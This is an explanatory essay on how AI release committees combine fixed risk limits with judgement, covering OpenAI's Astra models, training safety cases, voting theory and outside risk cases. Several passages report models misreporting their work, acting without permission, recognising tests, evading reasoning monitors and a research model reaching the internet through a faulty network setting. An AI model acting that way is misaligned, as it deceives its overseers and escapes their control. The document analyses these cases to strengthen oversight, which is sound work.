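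OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, with its cyber functions restricted. The framework allowed the release despite the model's Critical rating for cyber capability, because a Critical rating doesn't block release if the safeguards are sufficient.

### A restriction makes a different system

The same failed judgement can lead to either a veto, which rejects the system the assessors examined, or a restriction. A restricted system is a new system, so the assessors have to examine it again.

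Suppose System B's developer responds to the 1.2% risk of biological misuse by restricting detailed biology answers to approved laboratories. Assessors then estimate that risk at 0.5%. But laboratory accounts are now worth stealing, and the company has to store the applicants' documents, so the risk of cyber misuse rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The other two risks stay at 0.1% each, so the total is 0.9%. The restricted system meets both of the committee's limits, though the original System B still fails.

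The approval applies only while the restriction lasts. If the developer later opens the biology function to everyone, the committee can't rely on the 0.5% figure. The committee also needs evidence that the restriction works, such as how often outsiders get an approved account.

Restricting who can use a function is most effective against deliberate misuse. It does much less to stop an agent from using its cyber skills on its own initiative while doing ordinary work for a legitimate customer. OpenAI therefore needed separate evidence about Astra's behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published assessment of the model, has a chapter on alignment and another on how well monitors can detect misbehaviour, as well as one on the Preparedness Framework's categories. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also carried out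 alignment evaluations.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of evidence about its alignment. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would push ahead without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

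Neither problem is one of the tracked categories in the 2025 framework, which cover biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authority and telling users about its work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI may have had internal limits for these tests, but Jain compared the model with its predecessor and didn't mention any limit the model had failed to meet.

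OpenAI in effect vetoed GPT-6.1 despite its other strengths, but it seems to have reached that decision by holistic judgement. This is a reason to leave room for judgement, since a committee that checked only the three tracked categories might have released the model. The decision applied only to that version, because OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model had Critical cyber capability and High biological capability. It was also OpenAI's first public release with High capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI planned to offer versions with fewer cyber refusals only to a small, separately approved group.

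On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. In at least some tests, it was also better at avoiding detection by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted how readily it refuses high-risk requests.

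OpenAI therefore doesn't reject every model that is worse than its predecessor in some respect. It presumably weighed how serious the problems were, how well the safeguards dealt with them, and perhaps how useful the model was. That can be reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how much more deceptive GPT-6.2 would have had to be for OpenAI to hold it back too.

OpenAI warns that a model doing AI research could alter test code or mislead researchers about experiments, which could weaken the safety measures for later models. This is harder to prevent if the model can also evade monitors more easily. Separate findings on self-improvement and monitoring don't show how likely these two problems are to occur together.

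### Alignment, containment and monitoring

OpenAI's proposal for training safety cases, published on 28 September 2026, deals with similar combinations earlier in a model's development. OpenAI divides the technical safeguards into alignment training, which makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful; containment, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed; and monitoring, which helps staff stop an attempt before it does much damage.

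These safeguards can partly compensate for each other. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model attempts to escape during a training run, a 5% chance that an attempt gets past containment, and a 10% chance that monitoring then fails to stop it in time. The combined risk is 2% × 5% × 10%, or 0.01%. If the chance of an attempt were 20% instead, the developer could keep the combined risk the same by reducing the chance of getting past containment to 0.5%. OpenAI reasons similarly. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-wide controls once the model has wider access.

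As with other layers of protection, the true risk is higher if the safeguards tend to fail together. For example, a model capable enough to find a gap in its sandbox may also be better than average at hiding its intentions from a monitor.

Some of OpenAI's recommendations aim to prevent one safeguard from weakening another. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI advises developers to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during training. If graders penalised suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to conceal them, which would make monitors that read its reasoning less useful. OpenAI also suggests using partly trained versions of the new model to attack the sandboxes, so that the attacker has roughly the right ability.

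OpenAI recommends fixed limits within this flexible approach. It says developers should measure whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for this. A veto makes sense here because test recognition undermines the evidence for alignment. A stronger sandbox would reduce the harm a misaligned model could do, but wouldn't make its test results more trustworthy. OpenAI also recommends a monitoring system that alerts staff and automatically pauses a training run before harm occurs.

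Eight days before OpenAI published the proposal, it stopped work because of a containment failure. A research model in training had used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The safeguards are supposed to cover for each other in normal operation, but OpenAI treated an actual breach of one as a reason to stop. It has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, although staff or a monitor must still notice the problem first.

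In August OpenAI also began designing its network controls so that breaking into one program or shared service would not be enough to reach the internet. This resembles the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

### What outside reviewers check

Most outside reviewers test one category of risk, which is useful but leaves the company to combine the results. For example, several organisations examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI's own tests showed little change in biological capability since GPT-6 Astra, but thezvi reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found improvements in some areas and declines in others, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. In cybersecurity, UK AISI placed the model among the most capable, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

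Such disagreements matter because the advisory group needs one answer for each category. Averaging the results would hide the possibility that Sequitur's methods revealed abilities the other tests missed. For a capability limit, giving more weight to the highest well-supported result is usually safer, because a model that succeeds in one sound test has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring it out. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, which he considers the best fit to the evidence but not an established fact.

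Few outsiders have examined a developer's overall rating. METR did so in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work or oversight. Anthropic judged the risk of a resulting catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed with this rating but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Reviewers who see only a final rating can't check the reasoning behind it. This matters because, if the rating depends on an argument that reviewers would reject, the developer has to find better support before applying the same argument to a more capable model.

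Such a review also covers only the risks in the report. METR's agreement about sabotage didn't show that Anthropic's total risk was acceptable, because the report didn't cover misuse.

Companies keep much of the control over outside reviews. In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its capability tests, though OpenAI would decide how often. In the 2025 version, it says it will arrange outside evaluations when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Outside experts give evidence to the Safety Advisory Group but do not vote on the release.

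The table compares the main frameworks. "Blocks release" means that the company's rules or the Code call for holding back the model until something changes.

| Framework | What assessors judge | What blocks release | Is there a test of total risk? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Risk with safeguards in each of four categories | Any rating above medium | No | Company leadership; the board can reverse |
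| OpenAI, 2025 | Capability and safeguards in each of three categories | Insufficient safeguards for any High or Critical capability | No | Company leadership; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI governance framework, 2026 | Residual risk across four categories | Risk above acceptable levels | No separate test in the public summary | As in the 2025 framework, with EU oversight by the Irish subsidiary's board |
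| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case for each critical capability level reached | Any inadequate safety case | No numerical ceiling | A governance body inside the company |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Capabilities, threats and safeguards together | No fixed result | An overall judgement, without a numerical ceiling | Company leadership |
| EU Code of Practice | Each systemic risk and the overall risk | Either one being unacceptable | Yes, but each company sets the criteria | The company, which must justify its decision |

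## How can a release committee combine fixed limits with judgement?

Companies leave many release judgements to groups, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members can disagree about which component has failed. Suppose three reviewers judge whether a system is within its limit in each of three harm categories. They all accept the veto rule, so each supports release only if they think the system passes every category.

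| | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Unsanctioned action | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Fails | Passes | Passes | No |
| Reviewer 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Passes | Passes | Fails | No |
| Majority | Passes | Passes | Passes | No |

Every category passes by two votes to one, so the committee releases the system if it votes on each category and then applies the veto rule, but unanimously rejects it if it votes directly on release. The reviewers have all reasoned correctly and agree on the rule, but the rule leaves open whose judgement of a category counts.

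Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, though legal scholars noticed it earlier in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges find that the contract was valid, and two find that the defendant broke it, but only one finds both. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on each issue separately, but not if they vote directly on liability.

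*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example with the same pattern as the table. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they can bear the loss of pay, but nobody supports buying the guard.

The votes can also be months apart. A committee might accept an output filter in March and a monitor in June, then find in September that most members oppose the release that those two decisions imply.

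### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve it

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims and whether both are true. Each member's judgements are complete (the member takes a position on every question), consistent, and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the claims he or she has accepted). A procedure turns the members' judgements into the group's, and List and Pettit asked it to meet three conditions:

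- universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such members' views
- anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap views with each other
- systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the votes on that question, and in the same way for every question.

Their theorem states that no procedure can meet all three conditions and always produce group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

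Suppose three reviewers judge two claims. One accepts both, and the other two each accept a different one. Each claim then has two votes, "both claims are true" has one, and "at least one claim is false" has two. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the committee accepts a statement depends only on how many votes it gets. To be complete and consistent, the committee must accept exactly one of "both claims are true" and "at least one claim is false". If it accepts statements with two votes and rejects those with one, it accepts each claim but denies that both are true. If it does the reverse, it accepts that both claims are true but rejects each of them.

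A committee therefore has to give something up. It can drop systematicity by voting only on the components and deriving the release decision from those votes. But it then has to agree on what the components are, which may be difficult because one reviewer's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, a reviewer who is certain that the system is unsafe may infer that one of the component votes was wrong.

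The committee can drop anonymity by letting one person decide, as OpenAI does with its chief executive. It can also try to reach agreement through discussion, though full agreement isn't necessary. Majority voting gives consistent answers if there is an odd number of reviewers and they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority's answers are then those of the reviewer in the middle. Such a line is possible if the reviewers differ only in how strict they are, but not for the reviewers in the table, who are each strict about something different.

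Another option is to give up completeness and accept a statement only if it has a large majority. List and Pettit report that for *k* questions, a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. With three categories and the release decision, *k* is 4, so a statement needs more than three quarters of the votes, and three reviewers would have to be unanimous. In the table, they would agree only that the committee should not release the system, and would have no joint position on any category.

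List and Pettit think most groups that worked this way could hardly get anything done. A release committee is better placed than most, because it can hold a system back whenever it has no joint position. This fits Buhl and colleagues' view that a developer has to show its system is safe.

### Which vote is more accurate?

If there is a correct answer to whether each component is acceptable, we can ask which voting procedure is more likely to find it. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare the two procedures for a university department deciding whether a candidate deserves a permanent job, which requires both good teaching and good research. They assume that each voter has the same chance, above 50%, of judging each component correctly, and that all errors are independent.

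Under the same assumptions, suppose three reviewers each assess three components and are right about each one 80% of the time. A majority is then right about a given component with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%. The table also includes a stricter rule under which every reviewer must accept every component.

| Voting rule | Chance of releasing an acceptable system | Chance of releasing a system with one unacceptable component |
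|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each component | 72% | 8.3% |
| Majority vote on release | 52% | 4.5% |
| Every reviewer must accept every component | 13% | 0.2% |

Voting on release blocks more unacceptable systems than voting on components does, but it also blocks more acceptable ones. The best rule therefore depends on how harmful a wrong release is compared with a wrong rejection. If acceptable and unacceptable systems are equally common, voting on components is best when a wrong release is less than about five times as harmful, voting on release is best between about five and nine times, and the strict rule is best from about nine to 64 times. Above 64 times, the committee would do better to hold back every system than to use any of these rules.

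Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on components is usually more accurate, but that voting on the conclusion can do better when the committee is small, its members are less competent and few candidates deserve approval. In those conditions, many correct rejections are lucky. A reviewer may reject a dangerous system because of a fault it doesn't have and miss the real one.

If the committee wants the right decision for the right reasons, voting on components is always at least as good as voting directly on the release decision. When most reviewers are right about every component, the majority on each component is also right, but every majority can be right even if no single reviewer is right about everything. In the example, component votes have a 72% chance of getting all three components right, compared with a 52% chance that most reviewers each get all three right. The reasons matter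 because the developer will use them to decide what to fix. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) also find that voting on components is the most accurate method under certain constraints, though it isn't always easy to put into practice.

Adding reviewers to a committee can make its vote on release less accurate. If there are 14 components and each reviewer is right about each one 95% of the time, a reviewer will accept an acceptable system only 49% of the time. The more such reviewers there are, the more likely a majority is to reject it.

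Alabert, Farré and Montes (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma*, look for the voting rule for decisions with two components that minimises a weighted sum of the chances of a wrong approval and a wrong rejection. Suppose wrongly approving a release is *k* times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, where *k* is at least 2. Their result implies that majority voting on each component is the best rule only if each reviewer is right at least *k*/(*k* + 1) of the time. For *k* = 10 that is 91%, and for *k* = 100 it is 99%. If reviewers are less accurate, the committee should require larger majorities, and in extreme cases even a unanimous vote for release shouldn't be enough.

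They also prove that voting on the conclusion is never the best rule in their model, although it sometimes beats majority voting on components. Suppose that in one case, two of three reviewers accept both components and the third rejects both. In another, one reviewer accepts both and the other two each reject a different component. Either way, each component has two votes for and one against, so the evidence is equally strong. But a vote on release approves the system in the first case and rejects it in the second.

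These results depend on the reviewers making independent errors, which is doubtful if they have all read the same safety case. The reviewers may also have different expertise. In the opening example, perhaps the biologist rejects the claim about biological misuse, the security specialist rejects the one about cyber misuse, and so on. Voting on components would then let two non-specialists overrule the specialist every time. Assume the specialist is right 95% of the time, the other two are each right 65% of the time, and the component was equally likely to be acceptable or not beforehand. If only the specialist rejects it, there is about a 15% chance that it is acceptable. The committee should then give the specialist's vote more weight, or require the developer to answer the objection before anyone votes.

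### Veto thresholds inside a weighted score

Even when reviewers agree on the risks, they have to choose a rule for combining them. One simple option is to use a weighted score and also limit the risk in each category. Suppose the committee sets a ceiling of 100 expected deaths a year, using the severities from the earlier example. A system with a 3% risk of cyber misuse and no other risk would fall under the ceiling, at 90 expected deaths a year, but a 1% limit in each category would still block it.

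ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s, builds the veto into the comparison. To test whether one option is at least as good as another, analysts add up the weights of the criteria on which it does at least as well and check that they reach a set share of the total. But if the option is worse on any one criterion by more than a chosen veto threshold, it fails the test no matter how well it does elsewhere.

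A release committee could compare each system with a reference profile, as one version of ELECTRE does. Suppose the profile has a 0.5% risk in each category and the weights are 10, 3, 2 and 2, as before. To pass, a system's risks must be no higher than the profile's in categories that together have at least 60% of the weight. The veto rejects any system with a risk more than 0.5 percentage points above the profile. System A passes because it meets the profile on biological misuse and theft of weights, which have 12/17 (71%) of the weight, and none of its risks triggers the veto. System B fails because it meets the profile in categories with only 7/17 (41%) of the weight. The veto would reject it whatever the weights, because its risk of biological misuse is 0.7 points above the profile.

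The weights in ELECTRE work like numbers of votes. System B gets the same credit for a cyber risk of 0.1% as it would for one of 0.5%, so improving a category that already passes can't make up for a failure elsewhere. This limits trade-offs between risks, but it discards information about how large the risks are. A small error in an estimate can also trigger a veto, though some versions of ELECTRE reduce this problem by letting opposition to an option grow gradually between two thresholds.

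Analysts have used these methods widely in environmental and public planning, which shows that people find them workable. But it is weak evidence that the methods are accurate, because planners usually can't find out what would have happened under another choice. The committee also has to choose a profile, weights and veto thresholds, and any of these can change the verdict.

### Category limits with a total limit

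The release committee's own rule, which allows a risk of at most 1% in each category and 2% in total, is easier to explain. The category limits stop a developer from concentrating the risk in one kind of harm, and the total limit stops it from accumulating many risks that are each just within the category limit.

The total limit has an effect only if it is lower than the sum of the category limits, as it is here (2% against 4%). A category limit has an effect only if it is lower than the total limit, which is also true here (1% against 2%).

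A total limit can also cover risks that don't belong to any category. The committee could keep part of it in reserve, for example by capping the sum of the listed risks at 1.5% and leaving 0.5 percentage points for interactions and unlisted harms. System B's listed risks would just meet that cap, and an interaction as large as System A's, at 0.3%, would fit within the reserve. The size of the reserve would be partly a guess, but a company could improve the guess by checking how many of its past incidents were missing from its lists.

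The protection from a total limit follows from arithmetic, but a committee still needs evidence that the estimates are good enough to add together, and for AI it is doubtful that they are. A committee might therefore use the total limit mainly to expose disagreements, since a specialist who calls a risk "low" has to give a figure before anyone can add it to the others.

### Separate assessments before an overall verdict

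The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed the mediating assessments protocol to improve the judgement itself. Their article *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommends it for choices such as whether to buy a competitor or launch a product.

In *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a protocol in which a group first divides a decision into separate assessments. Wherever possible, assessors take an "outside view", starting from what happened in similar cases. For example, an assessor estimating how long an output filter will resist attack would begin with how long earlier filters lasted. Assessors work as independently as possible, and the group then reviews each assessment separately at the decision meeting.

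The members form an overall verdict only after making the separate assessments. According to NZ Herald, Kahneman said that one purpose of the protocol was "basically to delay intuition". If members decide early that they like a system, they may interpret all the remaining evidence in its favour. Recording the separate assessments also makes it harder to ignore one later.

Most of the supporting evidence comes from research on job interviews. In a traditional interview, the interviewer talks to the candidate and forms an overall impression, much as a committee might after reading a safety case. In the 1950s, Kahneman designed a different kind of interview for Israeli army recruits. Interviewers rated six traits separately and gave an overall impression only at the end. In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he reports that the sum of the ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better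 than the army's old interviews had, and that the final impression did about as well as the sum.

This suggests that intuition can be useful once people have assessed the parts carefully, but it doesn't show that their final verdict is better than one produced by a formula using the same ratings.

Independent assessments can miss harms that arise from interactions between components, as happened when specialists tested System A's agents separately. A committee using the protocol should therefore have interactions assessed separately, and give those assessors access to the evidence from all the other assessments.

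A committee can combine the protocol with fixed limits. Specialists would submit their estimates before they knew the overall result. The committee would then compare the estimates with the limits before discussing release. Committee members may be executives with little technical training, so Barrett and colleagues recommend using diagrams more than text to show how confident assessors are in each part of the case.

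### Can judgement override a failed limit?

A committee with fixed limits has to decide when its members may override the result. With a one-way override, they may hold back a system that meets every limit, but they can't release one that fails any of them. With a two-way override, they may do either.

Suppose the limits alone would let through 10% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones, while the members' judgement alone would let through 20% and 90%. If their errors are independent, a one-way override lets through 2% of dangerous systems (10% × 20%) and 72% of safe ones (80% × 90%). An unrestricted two-way override lets through 20% and 90%, because the members' judgement decides every case.

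Limits may still influence committee members who are free to ignore them. A member might hesitate to approve a system that has breached one. But this depends on the member's character, and a company with a launch date usually pushes for release.

A one-way override also makes sense because wrongly releasing a system can do more harm than wrongly holding one back. When a disaster would be far worse than a delay, even a small chance of preventing the disaster can justify holding back a system that has passed, whereas members would have to be almost certain that a failed system was safe before releasing it. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows why members need at least the power to hold back a system that has passed, since the problems were outside OpenAI's tracked categories.

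Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking after release whether a safety case still holds, and withdraw the system's certification if new evidence invalidates the case. For instance, users may find new jailbreaks, or the system may learn something that makes it more dangerous.

There are good arguments for allowing exceptions in the other direction, because a limit may be wrong or may not fit a system that nobody imagined when setting it. Feakins and colleagues similarly object to turning safety cases into hard standards, which they regard as rigid, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting.

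A system that fails a limit may still be safer than the one it would replace. Suppose the developer wants to replace its current system, which carries a 1.6% yearly risk of biological misuse, with System B, which carries a 1.2% risk. If the committee blocks System B and leaves the old system running, people face a higher risk than if it had approved the replacement. It would be better to withdraw the old system too, but hospitals and other customers may depend on it, and withdrawing it suddenly could also cause harm.

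If committee members can never make an exception to a limit, they may instead press an assessor to lower an estimate, which is worse than making an exception openly. One compromise is to let a separate body grant exceptions, with published reasons and an expiry date. Another is to let the committee change a limit only for all systems at once and only after a delay, so that it can't write a new rule for the system it is reviewing.

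### Do benefits and competitors count?

The rules so far cover only risk. A system that helps hospitals diagnose patients or helps companies repair security flaws may save more lives than it endangers, and a committee that ignores this could do harm by refusing to release it. The objection to counting benefits is that the benefits and the risks often go to different people. The developer earns money from a release, while people who never use the system may suffer from a biological attack. The developer also usually supplies the estimate of the benefits. And if a large enough benefit can justify any risk, the limits no longer constrain the committee.

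Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses fixed limits for very high and very low risks, and judgement for those in between. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Below about 1 in a million, the regulator usually requires no further reduction.

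Under a similar scheme, no benefit could justify System B's 1.2% risk of biological misuse. If the developer reduced the risk to 0.8%, the committee could still ask for a better filter if one was cheap and effective. It could also weigh the benefits when choosing between a full and a restricted release. This keeps the protection of a fixed limit without treating every option that meets it as equally good.

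OpenAI takes competitors' conduct into account because a safeguard achieves less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A careful developer that stops may also lose customers and influence to a careless one. But developers have an incentive to exaggerate how dangerous their competitors' models are.

The argument about competitors also applies much better to some harms than to others. An attacker who can't get biological advice from System B may get it elsewhere, so the availability of other models affects how much risk B adds. But if System A's agents shut down a hospital's computers, the harm is no smaller because another company's agents might have done the same elsewhere. The same is true of theft of model weights, because keeping one company's weights safe protects people even if another company has had its own stolen.

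A committee could record both the full risk of misuse and the part that the release would add. It would compare the full risk with the limit, then use the added risk to choose between systems or restrictions that meet the limit. A developer would find this rule frustrating when its competitors are reckless, but it could apply its own limits without having to judge their safeguards.

### An outside case against release

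All these rules work only if the committee hears about the risks. The developer writes the safety case, knows the system best and usually wants to release it. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that safety arguments often leave out important dangers, and that evaluators may not notice. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave, who reached a similar conclusion in his review of the Nimrod accident. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that people would focus on how a system might fail.

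Clymer and colleagues want to combine fixed limits with judgement. They propose that third-party experts write a risk case arguing that the system is dangerous. Evaluators would consider it alongside the developer's safety case, as a court hears two sides in a trial. Each side would reply to the other several times, partly in person. Regulators could fund the groups that write the risk case to make sure that at least as much expert effort goes into it as into the safety case.

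One proposed model for the discussion is the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees. These consist of outside experts, often let the public take part, publish discussions that don't involve trade secrets, and hold a formal vote.

A risk case could help with several of the problems in this section, because the people writing it would look for harms outside the developer's categories and for interactions between components. In System A, they might ask what happens when one agent sends another a dangerous request, instead of testing whether each agent behaves well alone. They would also give the committee a reason to question an estimate of 0.95% when the limit is 1%.

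Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of risk cases, pointing out that safety engineering authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Clymer and colleagues discuss the idea only briefly, although the International AI Safety Report has since cited their recommendation.

The objection is stronger against replacing safety cases than against adding a second document. If a developer had to present only the dangers, nobody would have to explain why the system was safe enough, but a developer who must provide both documents still has to make that argument. The rejection is still a reason to test the idea before requiring it, because a risk case has drawbacks. The outside group needs deep access to the system, which companies may resist, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. A committee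 without technical expertise may also side with whoever argues better.

Using the outside challengers that Barrett and colleagues recommend would take less work, because they look for flaws in the safety case without writing a full opposing one. With either approach, the committee should decide in advance whether an unanswered objection blocks release. If it does, the challengers have a kind of veto and could delay a safe system with objections that nobody can settle. If it only informs the vote, members under pressure can ignore it. A reasonable compromise is to let an unanswered objection block release if it is specific and would, if correct, mean that the risk exceeds a limit.

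### Every rule applied to Systems A and B

The table gives the results for the two invented systems. It shows System A's verdict with and without the 0.3% risk from interaction between its agents, which raises its total risk from 2.1% to 2.4%. The expected deaths are calculated by counting the interaction risk as unsanctioned action, which would kill 2,000 people on average. "Depends on category" means that System A passes unless the specialists count more than a third of the interaction risk as cyber misuse.

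| Rule | System A without the interaction | System A with the interaction | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% in each category | Passes | Depends on category | Fails (biological misuse, 1.2%) |
| At most 0.5% in each category | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| At most 2% in total | Fails (2.1%) | Fails (2.4%) | Passes (1.5%) |
| At most 1% in each category and 2% in total | Fails | Fails | Fails |
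| At most 100 expected deaths | Passes (67) | Passes (73) | Fails (127) |
| At most 100 expected deaths and 1% in each category | Passes | Depends on category | Fails |
| ELECTRE, with 60% of the weight and a veto above 1% | Passes | Depends on category | Fails |
| Category and total limits, with a one-way override | Held back | Held back | Held back |
| Category and total limits, with an unrestricted two-way override | Members decide | Members decide | Members decide |
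| Holistic judgement, with or without separate assessments first | Members decide | Members decide, if they know about it | Members decide |
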